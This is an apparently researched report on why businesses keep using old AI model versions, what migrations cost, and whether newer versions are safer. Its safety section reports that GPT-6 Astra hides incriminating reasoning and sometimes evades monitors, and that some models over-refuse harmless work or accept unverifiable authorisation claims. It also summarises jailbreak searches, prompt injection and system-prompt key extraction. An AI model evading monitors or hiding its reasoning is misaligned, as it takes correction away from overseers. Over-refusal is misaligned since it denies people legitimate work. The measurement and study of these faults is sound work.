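The amount of code involved can't explain most late migrations. The median migration added 14 lines and deleted 6, across two files. Even so, 94 percent of migrations involved editing the program's source code, because developers had written the model's name there. The other 6 percent changed only settings or documentation.

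The work grew with the complexity of the application:

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Late, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent that uses tools | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches documents before answering | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The figure of nearly 700 lines for fine-tuned models comes from only 62 commits. Among migrations the two researchers had confirmed as genuine, the three more complex types had medians of 224 to 411 lines. The simplest applications needed about six lines and were late at least as often as the others.

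Some projects already had a layer between their code and the model, so that they could change models in one place. These projects accounted for only 3 percent of the migrations, and 70 percent of their migrations were late too.

Line counts don't include the testing a careful customer does before switching, but few commits show signs of such testing. A set of tests for comparing models was mentioned in 4.5 percent of commit messages, and 11 percent of the changes added a line that checked or evaluated results.

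Few customers left a developer when it retired a model. Of the 2,236 migrations whose message named the new model, 8 percent switched to another company's model and another 16 percent added a second company alongside the first. A survey of 150 technical decision-makers from the previous year had similar results. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter, found that over the past year 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 11 percent had changed provider, and 23 percent had not switched models. A fix in a developer's next model will therefore reach most of its existing customers once they move to a new model.

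### The customers Kim's study misses

Kim counted commits rather than traffic, so a student's abandoned project counts as much as a service with a million users. The study also misses private company code, projects that switched models without naming the old one in the commit message, and projects that never switched.

Kim also excluded commits made more than 30 days before the developer announced the retirement. That is reasonable in a study of how customers respond to retirements, but it leaves out everyone who upgraded when a better model came out. The 82 percent figure therefore applies only to customers who were still using the old model 30 days before the announcement, who may be a small minority of those who once used it.

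Most customers seem to have left Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic announced its retirement, and most of the rest seem to have stayed until the shutdown. Menlo Ventures reports that the model's share of Anthropic users fell from 83 to 16 percent within a month of Claude 4's release in May 2025. The survey was small and the firm has a stake in Anthropic, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic announced the retirement that August, and 91 percent of the migrations Kim matched to this model came after the October shutdown.

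### Old models in current traffic

Traffic data can show how large that remaining group is. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand companies that use Datadog's software to monitor their AI applications. In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in those records, nearly two years after its release. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 17 percent of the companies in its first month, but 19 percent still used Sonnet 4.5 and 22 percent used GPT-4o. Datadog's customers tend to take software reliability seriously and use cloud services more than most businesses, so they aren't typical.

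Gateways are another source. These services pass customers' requests on to many developers' models through a single connection. Portkey, which runs one, publishes the number of requests for each exact model name. In June 2026, the OpenAI models in its top 20 from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families had received about 3.3 billion requests, twice as many as those from all versions of GPT-5. An earlier reading from Portkey, in May, also gave a ratio of about two to one. (The raw counts are a better guide than Portkey's percentages, which add up to more than 100.)

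Only about 12 percent of those 3.3 billion requests used a dated snapshot name. Most used an alias such as `gpt-4o-mini`, but these aliases stay within one model, so their users were as far behind as customers who had pinned a date. This fits with Kim's results, in which two researchers looked for migrations caused by pinned snapshots and agreed on only 6 cases out of 118.

Cloud platforms that keep a model after its developer retires it can still carry a lot of its traffic. In March 2026, months after Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gateway Portkey reported 10.9 million requests for the model's October 2024 snapshot through Amazon Bedrock, more than for any other Claude model name. Sonnet 4.6 had more in total, about 12.2 million, split across three names. One large customer could account for much of a gateway's traffic to a model, so these counts don't show how many businesses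 had stayed.

Older versions also remain in use among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that any company can host them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that some of them work for. Customers were still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen releases, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together still had more traffic than the newer V3.2. The researchers warn that data from one quarter can't prove that customers were slow to move. Showing that would require following the same customers over time.

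### New models spread within weeks

Other gateway data shows customers moving much faster. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models on the gateway OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Use of a successful new model rose sharply and levelled off within a few weeks. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet visibly declined when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The cloud company Vercel has found the same on its own gateway, which more than 200,000 teams have used. Its *AI Gateway production index* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for most of the Sonnet family's tokens in its first full month, although the older versions were still available. Customers moved to the open-weight model GLM 5.2 even faster. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that it accounted for 76 percent of the GLM family's tokens in June 2026,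 despite being available for only about two weeks of that month.

Vercel says customers can switch models on its gateway by changing one line, which may attract those who like to switch. Even so, its newest figures show old versions in use alongside new ones. Between August and October 2026, 11.0 percent of teams used Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4 percent used Haiku 4.5, according to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*. A team that switched during that period counts towards both figures. But Haiku 4.5 was also the main model for 4.3 percent of teams, against 5.0 percent for its successor, so a good deal of its use was not left over from before a switch. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, was the main model for as many teams as Claude Opus 5.5.

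Spending data is mixed too. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) lists how businesses using Ramp's payment cards divided their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 had the largest share, 28.0 percent. Sonnet 4.6 had 8.3 percent, more than twice the share of the newer Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 1.3 percent.

How fast customers upgrade may also depend on the developer. In a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 75 percent of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production. OpenAI's customers still made significant use of older model families, which matches the heavy GPT-4o traffic at Datadog and Portkey. The survey also suggests that the high late share for Anthropic in Kim's study comes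 from a fairly small group of customers who had not upgraded earlier.

### Why fast adoption and slow departure can coexist

A new model can take most of the traffic without many customers leaving the old one, because total use is growing fast. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that K3 had 82 percent of all Kimi tokens on Vercel's gateway by the last week of July, yet the volume of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly. Fradkin saw a similar pattern with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose use rose sharply in early 2025 without a visible drop in any of the comparable models.

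In July 2026, 81 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that had not been on it six months earlier. This makes the drop in use of older models look larger than it was, because total volume had doubled since May. The other 19 percent equaled 38 percent of all the traffic in May. The size of a safety problem in an old model depends on how much people still use that model, which can stay the same while its share of a growing market falls.

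Companies also tend to add models rather than replace them. More than 70 percent of the organisations in Datadog's data used at least three. But Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, the last month of their data, so the typical application used just one. A company can therefore build a new product on this month's model and leave last year's product on the model it started with. That company would count as an early adopter, but users of the older product would still lack the newer model's fixes.

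Estimates of how fast customers switch also depend on whether usage is measured in requests or tokens. Borri and colleagues checked how many of OpenRouter's ten most popular models were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. The share was 80 percent when models were ranked by requests, but only 35 percent when they were ranked by tokens. This suggests that heavy users of tokens, such as coding agents, change models often, while applications that send many short requests keep the same model. Vercel reports its migration figures in tokens, so they probably make customers seem to switch faster than request counts would.

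First-month figures also include many people who are only trying a model out. Borri and colleagues found that about 5 percent of accounts that started using a model were still using it in the twelfth week. Some groups stay much longer. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that about 40 percent of users who adopted Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later. By then Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, though some of those users may have been using both.

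Customers of an API also have to act to get a newer model, because their software keeps requesting the model named in it, such as `gpt-4o`. Most ChatGPT users get a newer model automatically and have to choose an old one to keep it. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT but leave the API unchanged. By then, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Two months later, GPT-4o was still the most common model in Datadog's records. The two groups use AI for different things, so the difference in defaults can't explain the whole gap.

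## Why do customers stay on old versions?

Customers stay on old versions mainly because switching means retesting their software, which can take months the first time, and moving early often brings too little benefit to justify the work.

### What a migration involves

A careful migration has six steps:

1. Run the existing prompts, unchanged, on the new model and score the replies against a set of test cases. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* recommends starting this way.
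2. Go through the failures and work out what caused each one, such as an instruction that the new model reads differently.
3. Rewrite the prompts or code behind those failures.
4. Run all the tests again, because a change that repairs one case can break another, and repeat until they pass.
5. Compare the cost and speed of the two models.
6. Switch the real traffic to the new model.

Changing models takes more work when an application uses several prompts. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that one user's question may pass through a safety check, a step that classifies the request, a search, the answer and a formatting step. Each prompt needs its own tests when the model changes. They also advise teams to test the new model with the old prompts before rewriting anything, because otherwise they can't tell which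 change caused a failure.

Many customers seem to skip most of this testing, since Kim rarely found tests mentioned in migration commits. They save time, but they learn about problems from their users.

### Tursio's first migration took months

Tursio sells software that turns plain-language questions into database queries. It built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and later had to leave that model and its successor, GPT-4.5-preview, because OpenAI retired both. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues at Tursio (2025) report that the company's old prompts, which had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, passed 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview.

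Those are small losses, but Tursio's customers were sending it thousands of questions a day. If the tests resembled real use, a 2 percent failure rate would have meant dozens of bad answers daily.

Many of the failures occurred because the old prompts left instructions unstated. GPT-4-32k sorted results by date for questions about a trend "over time", while GPT-4.1 often didn't. Both newer models sometimes treated a column called `TIMES_LATE` as a date or time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't read. OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated ones. This improvement broke prompts that relied on the old behaviour.

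Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and some grew from a few lines to a page. All the tests then passed on GPT-4.1. The company also compiled 110 questions of three difficulty levels from its customers' past use, to try on each future model before running its full test suite. Tripathi and colleagues say the first migration took a couple of months and that this method cuts the time for a migration to a couple of weeks. These are rough figures from one company, but they suggest that much of the time spent on a first migration goes into building tests that later ones can reuse.

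### Verint's search for a replacement

Verint, which makes software for call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the company chose among the available models:

| What Verint checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Bias, privacy, licence, cost and availability in its regions | 11 models passed |
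| Replies in the required XML format | Two OpenAI open-weight models failed |
| Correct answers, "I don't know" answers and speed | Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 showed no clear gain in correctness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too slow |
| Style, such as avoiding "according to my sources" | Qwen3-32B failed when set to reason before answering |
| Regions, file handling and price | Verint chose Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files |

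The hard part was measuring correctness. Reading every answer would have taken too long, so Verint had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade them, and then corrected for the grader's mistakes. Three people checked 146 answers by hand. From these, Casey and colleagues estimated the true-positive rate (TPR), which is how often the grader accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is how often it accepts a wrong one. They assumed that an answer was equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, which gives:

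probability that an accepted answer is right = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

On Verint's own test questions, the rates were 0.905 and 0.375, so an accepted answer had about a 71 percent chance of being right and a rejected answer had a 13 percent chance. If the grader accepts ten more answers per hundred from a new model, Verint should therefore expect only about six more right answers.

After this correction, Qwen3-32B beat Claude 3 Haiku by 9.8 percentage points on Verint's questions (90 percent interval, 4 to 16) and by 6.4 points on a public set of questions. The tests were small, which made the intervals wide, but they were enough to show that the replacement was no worse.

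Verint hardly had to change its prompt. Casey and colleagues tried rewriting it for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, and none of the rewrites was clearly better overall. Tursio's experience was very different, perhaps because its product needs exact database commands, while Verint's answers questions in ordinary sentences from supplied documents. A customer can't easily know in advance whether its own migration will be more like Verint's or Tursio's.

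Claude Haiku 4.5, the replacement Anthropic recommended, gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and wasn't available in several of Verint's regions. Verint therefore stopped using Anthropic's models for this service, so a safety fix in Anthropic's next model won't reach the service's users.

### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose a business has 100 test cases and its old model passes 80 of them. The new model passes 8 cases that used to fail and fails 5 that used to pass:

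80 + 8 − 5 = 83

The average has risen by three points, but 5 of the 80 cases that used to work, about 6 percent, now fail. If all five are questions about refunds, the business could have a serious problem in one department despite the better score.

Xu and Wu (2026) measured this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* on three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public test questions 50 times, because the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. They called a question reliably better or worse if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

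| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
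| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, improved results on some questions and worsened them on others in every test. To check that this wasn't noise, Xu and Wu shuffled the models' answers 1,000 times. In at least 95 percent of the shuffles, no question met their criteria.

Some of the losses came from small formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring ignored these differences. They could break a program that expects an exact format, even if a person reading the reply might not notice them.

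These rates are probably higher than most businesses would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail and rejected easier ones where few answers could change. An application that asks a model for something it nearly always gets right should have fewer regressions.

Testing each case only once is a poor way to find regressions. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model, a right answer turned wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. Another 88 questions appeared to get worse but weren't reliable regressions. A team relying on a single run would have missed more than half the real regressions, and about half of those it found would have been doubtful.

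The computing needed to repeat the tests can be inexpensive. Each of Tursio's 110 questions uses about 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so running them all 50 times would take 33 million input tokens and 5.5 million output tokens. That would cost about $360 even at Bedrock's extended-access price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paying people to decide which changed answers matter and fix them costs more.

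### Better testing tools help only partly

Software can help people compare models. For *RETAIN*, Dixit, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers and researchers who struggled to spot differences between two models' outputs and work out their causes. They built a tool that describes the differences in words and tested it with 12 experienced prompt writers. Participants found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet.

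But many teams use a language model to grade their tests, as Verint did, and developers retire those models too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human judgements of how relevant a text is to a search query with those of successive models. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human judgements from 55.8 to 35.6 percent under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 percent under another. A customer who upgrades the grader and the application together may therefore be unable to tell which upgrade changed the test scores. Verint can check a new grader against its existing human judgements, and may need to because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026.

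OpenAI also told customers to move to another tool from Evals, the service they used to build and run such tests. It scheduled Evals to close on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks before the GPT-5 shutdown, when many customers would need their tests.

Predicting which answers will break could reduce the work, but customers of commercial APIs can't yet do this well. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in an answer, on small open-weight models. The best sign depended on the task and the models compared. Their methods also need access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial APIs don't provide. They suggest sending risky requests back to the old model, but those requests would miss any fix in the new weights, and this would only work until the developer retired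 the old model.

### Rejected settings and changing bills

Sometimes a request that worked with the old model returns an error with the new one. Many applications set a "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and developers often set it low to get consistent answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted both temperature and a related setting, `top_p`, but Sonnet 4.5 accepted only one of the two in a request. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any value other than the default, and Anthropic removed these settings for every model in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. It tells customers to guide the model through the prompt instead.

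Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists other requests that now fail, including those that force the model to use a particular tool or supply the first words of its reply. Sonnet 5.5 also reasons before answering unless the customer turns this off. This can break code that expects the answer at the start of the reply. Customers also pay for the reasoning, and it counts towards the limit on the reply's length.

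OpenAI's customers face similar changes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they have to remove temperature settings from requests that use reasoning. Applications that let GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol use tools need OpenAI's newer Responses API, so some customers have to replace the code that sends every request. GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o, can run with reasoning turned off, which makes it easier for older applications to adopt.

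Moving to a newer version can raise or lower a customer's costs. The same text produces about 30 percent more tokens on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 4.5, so it would cost about 30 percent more to send at the same price per token. A large photograph can use two and a half times as many tokens. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol used 36 percent more tokens than GPT-5.5 on the instruction test, but that GPT-5.5 had used about half as many as GPT-5.4 on mathematics. Customers have to measure the cost on their own work before they can budget for a move.

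### Fine-tuned models have no direct successor

Customers with a fine-tuned model have the strongest technical reason to wait, because no newer model has had their extra training. OpenAI's timetable makes replacing that model harder, because OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs from anyone on 6 January 2027, eight days before it retires fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A business that wants to train a replacement on OpenAI's service has to start before the cutoff, on a model that OpenAI will also retire eventually. It can also try to get the same behaviour from a newer model through longer prompts and examples, or fine-tune another company's model. Each option means redoing work it has already paid for, so it gains little by leaving early.

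### Approval before switching

Some businesses need approval for a new model before they can use it. Verint's vetting ruled out many models before anyone tested their answers, partly because of where the models would process customers' data or what it would cost to keep that data outside the United States. A customer may therefore be unable to use the model that Anthropic or OpenAI considers the natural successor, however good it is.

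Regulated businesses can face more checks. Badagi and colleagues say that AI systems that support decisions in regulated fields must be auditable, and Microsoft advises formally certifying high-risk applications before upgrading them. But Verint's vetting and Microsoft's advice concern companies' own procedures, so we can't infer from them how often regulators require fresh approval or how long it takes.

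### Who pays and who benefits

Customers pay for their own migration, but much of the benefit of a safety fix may go to other people. Economists call this an externality, and businesses tend to do too little of something when the benefits go to others.

A customer's incentive to upgrade depends on whom the fault harms. If an agent deletes files it shouldn't, the business loses its own data and has good reason to upgrade. If a chatbot flatters its users, the harm falls on them, and they may not notice or complain. If a model helps someone break into a computer system, the victim may have no connection with the business. Voluntary upgrades will probably spread fixes for the first kind of fault faster than fixes for the other two.

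New safeguards can also discourage customers from upgrading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger one of them. Customers upgrading from Sonnet 4.6 also face real-time checks for hacking requests for the first time. Anthropic applies these safeguards to newer models, so a business can avoid the extra refusals by keeping its older one.

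In a customer's tests, improved caution can look like a fault. GPT-6 Astra asks the user more questions when the answer could change the result. OpenAI presents this as better collaboration, but an automated job may stall because nobody is there to reply. OpenAI's guide includes prompts for customers who want the model to carry on without asking.

The tests customers use to decide whether to switch versions may also not measure safety improvements. Verint compared correctness, refusals, style and speed, and used the rate of wrong answers as a proxy for harm. Being better at resisting flattery or misuse would not have helped a model in that comparison.

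Customers who wait also migrate less often. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 before it retired Sonnet 4.5. At Tursio's figure of two weeks per migration, a customer who adopted each new version would have spent six weeks migrating, while one who went straight from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 would have spent about two. The second customer would still have made most of the same code changes, but would have tested them only once.

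Staying on an old version until its retirement approaches is often reasonable for customers, although Anthropic recommends moving as soon as possible. The case for waiting may weaken as AI does more of the migration work. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents that can update a project for a new model, and 43 percent of the commits that Kim matched to a retirement listed an AI assistant as co-author. These agents reduce the editing work, but someone still has to decide whether the new model's answers are acceptable.

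Some customers may never have decided to stay. Kim notes that the retirement e-mail goes to whoever created the account, who may be an outside contractor, and several programmers only learned that their model was gone when their software began returning errors.

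## Does moving to the newer version make an application safer?

Moving to a newer version usually makes an application safer against the faults the model's developer worked on, especially when the move spans several versions. But a single upgrade can make a particular fault worse. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, for example, made the model more prone to flattery. Customers who want to know whether an upgrade fixes a given fault need a measurement of that fault, and some published measurements are much stronger evidence than others.

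### Gains that developers have measured

OpenAI has published several large before-and-after differences. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, changed its responses to users in distress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to redirect the agent reading it. OpenAI has also published a figure for jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, in this case to get prohibited help with hacking.

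| What the score counts | Older version | Newer version | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses about mental health, including psychosis and mania | GPT-5, 15 August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 27% | 92% |
| Good responses about suicide and self-harm | GPT-5, 15 August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 77% | 91% |
| Good responses to emotional reliance on the model | GPT-5, 15 August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 50% | 97% |
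| Prompt injections resisted | Apparently GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Hacking jailbreaks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 91.5% |

Successful prompt-injection attacks fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. This gain looks like the smallest in percentage points, but it matters for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

For the GPT-5 scores, an automated grader checked responses to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which can exaggerate the difference between versions. Suppose two models each fail 10 percent of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only the first model's failures, the first model would score 0 percent and the second about 90 percent, although they are equally safe.

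Results from real use suggest that the model did improve, but by less than the tests implied in two of the three areas. In the mental health test, poor responses fell by 89 percent (from 73 to 8 percent of the total), while OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65 percent in difficult mental health conversations in ChatGPT's actual traffic. For emotional reliance, the fall was 94 percent in the test and about 80 percent in traffic. OpenAI also reports a 65 percent fall for suicide and self-harm, but it had introduced other safeguards along with the new model, so the new weights may not account for the whole fall.

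Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model many API customers were still using. They found that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses, depending on the area. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even expert judgements of what counts as a good response are uncertain.

The same update slightly worsened a few other results. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), scores rose in 12 of 13 categories of prohibited content but fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent for extremism. On a test of short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. These changes are small enough that they might be due to chance.

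GPT-6 Astra shows a bigger trade-off. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors during tests, it sometimes succeeded.

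Results for Anthropic's recent models are also mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious hacking requests much more reliably, but also refuses more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside prompt-injection test, but it behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, partly because it was more likely to cooperate with misuse and to accept users' claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

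### A newer version can be less safe

Independent studies have found cases where the newer version was less safe. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. A search program repeatedly altered 400 harmful requests to get past each model's refusals. It kept the most effective prompt for each combination of disguise and type of harm, and another AI model judged the replies.

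| Generation | Size (billions of weights) | Harmful replies after the search | Harmful replies to the original requests | Replies after the search that weren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3% | 5.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7% | 11.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3% | 4.6% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the least safe on all three measures. However, Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and the Gemma 2 results ranged from 9.7 to 30.6 percent. All three Gemma 3 results were higher than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 result, but with so few runs, the p-value for comparing two models can't go below 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three are this extreme. That is above the usual threshold for significance, so Mitra doesn't claim the difference is statistically significant.

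Mitra suspects that adding the ability to read images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 can also read images and had the lowest rate, so this ability doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. The models also grew with each generation, and the study can't separate the effects of size, training and design.

The overall rate can also hide a change in the kind of harm. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, the success rate of cybercrime prompts fell from 47 to 2 percent, but the success rate of misinformation prompts rose from 17 to 53 percent. The misinformation results varied widely between Gemma 4's three runs. Still, a news website and a software company could reasonably disagree about which generation was safer.

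Attacks developed against one generation of Gemma rarely worked on the others. When Mitra replayed prompts developed against the other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5 to 6.7 percent drew a harmful reply. Someone who tested Gemma 3 only with the prompts developed against Gemma 2 would have seen the rate of harmful replies fall from 19 percent to below 7 and concluded that the upgrade had made the model safer, but a fresh search for attacks on Gemma 3 found a rate of 33.7 percent.

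In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,357 harmful texts and asked them to do nine ordinary tasks with each, such as translating or summarising it. GPT-4 Turbo produced a harmful response in 1.9 of the nine tasks on average, and the much newer GPT-5.2 did so in 3.2.

The change depended heavily on the subject. For violent texts the average rose from 1.6 to 7.3 jobs out of nine, but for sexual texts it fell from 3.7 to 2.8. Results also moved in both directions between successive snapshots of the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 4.0 to 3.6 and back to 4.0 across three snapshots, and GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1.7 to 1.9 between its preview and its April 2024 snapshot.

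Some customers wouldn't count these responses as a fault. A social network may need to translate threats for its moderators, and refusals would make their work harder. Chu and colleagues treat every such translation as a failure, so their results show that newer models process more harmful material, but they don't show that every application using those models becomes more dangerous.

Older and newer snapshots also differ in how easily secrets can be extracted from them. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put a secret key in each model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attempts succeeded 4.6 percent of the time against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 percent of the time against the January 2024 snapshot. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 1.0 percent for the first snapshot to 0.1 percent for the second.

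An upgrade can also weaken an application whose purpose is safety. Evertz and colleagues used three OpenAI models to detect hateful tweets. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 caught 82 percent of them, but GPT-4.1 caught only 62 percent, apparently because it applied a narrower definition of hate.

Jailbreak resistance has also both improved and declined across recent Claude models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better than Opus 4.8, but that its successor, Fable 5.1, was less resistant than either.

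### More secure code over several versions

The most detailed evidence across several model versions concerns the security of AI-written code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven developers on 119 programming tasks in five languages. They asked for each program 100 times without mentioning security. One automatic check tested whether the program worked, and another ran an attack on it.

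In all seven families, the newest flagship model produced more code that was both working and secure than the first one did, but progress was not always steady. About 30 of every 100 programs from GPT-4o worked but were insecure, compared with about 10 for GPT-5 and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this measure, a customer gained a lot by moving from GPT-4o to either newer model, but nothing by moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

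Google's results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Per 100 programs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 69 | 94 |
| Working and secure | About 38 | About 66 |
| Working but insecure | About 31 | 28 |
| Insecure share of working programs | About 44% | About 30% |

The newer model wrote many more working programs, and a smaller share of them were insecure, so the number of working but insecure programs hardly changed. A business has to decide whether the number or the share better reflects its risk.

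Some newer models were less secure than their predecessors on some weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses where models did worst overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro brought back a weakness that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated, in which a program runs text from a user as if it were code.

One loss in security came from a more sophisticated solution to a text-search task. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search, but the newest ones let the caller supply a search pattern in a more powerful format, which an attacker can use to tie up the computer. A test of whether the program works would not have caught this.

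Two weaknesses remained in nearly every model. One is that the program copies a user's message into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. Upgrading the model is unlikely to help with this, but a human reviewer or a safe logging function can.

The study's tasks are single functions rather than large projects, several weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, and newer models may have seen the tasks during training. That exposure could inflate the improvements, but it can't explain the regressions. Santos de Moura and colleagues left Claude out because an earlier study had tested it on the same tasks and found that its gap between working code and secure code was narrowing.

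### What a fair comparison holds constant

To find out whether new weights fix a fault, a tester has to change the weights and keep everything else as constant as possible. The first step is to name the two exact snapshots. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 research papers on language models and security and found that 53 of them did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work.

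A comparison of the two versions should use the same prompts for both. But an old prompt may suit the old model better, so a second comparison should give each version a prompt adapted to it. If the new version is safer only with the adapted prompt, customers need that prompt as well as the new weights.

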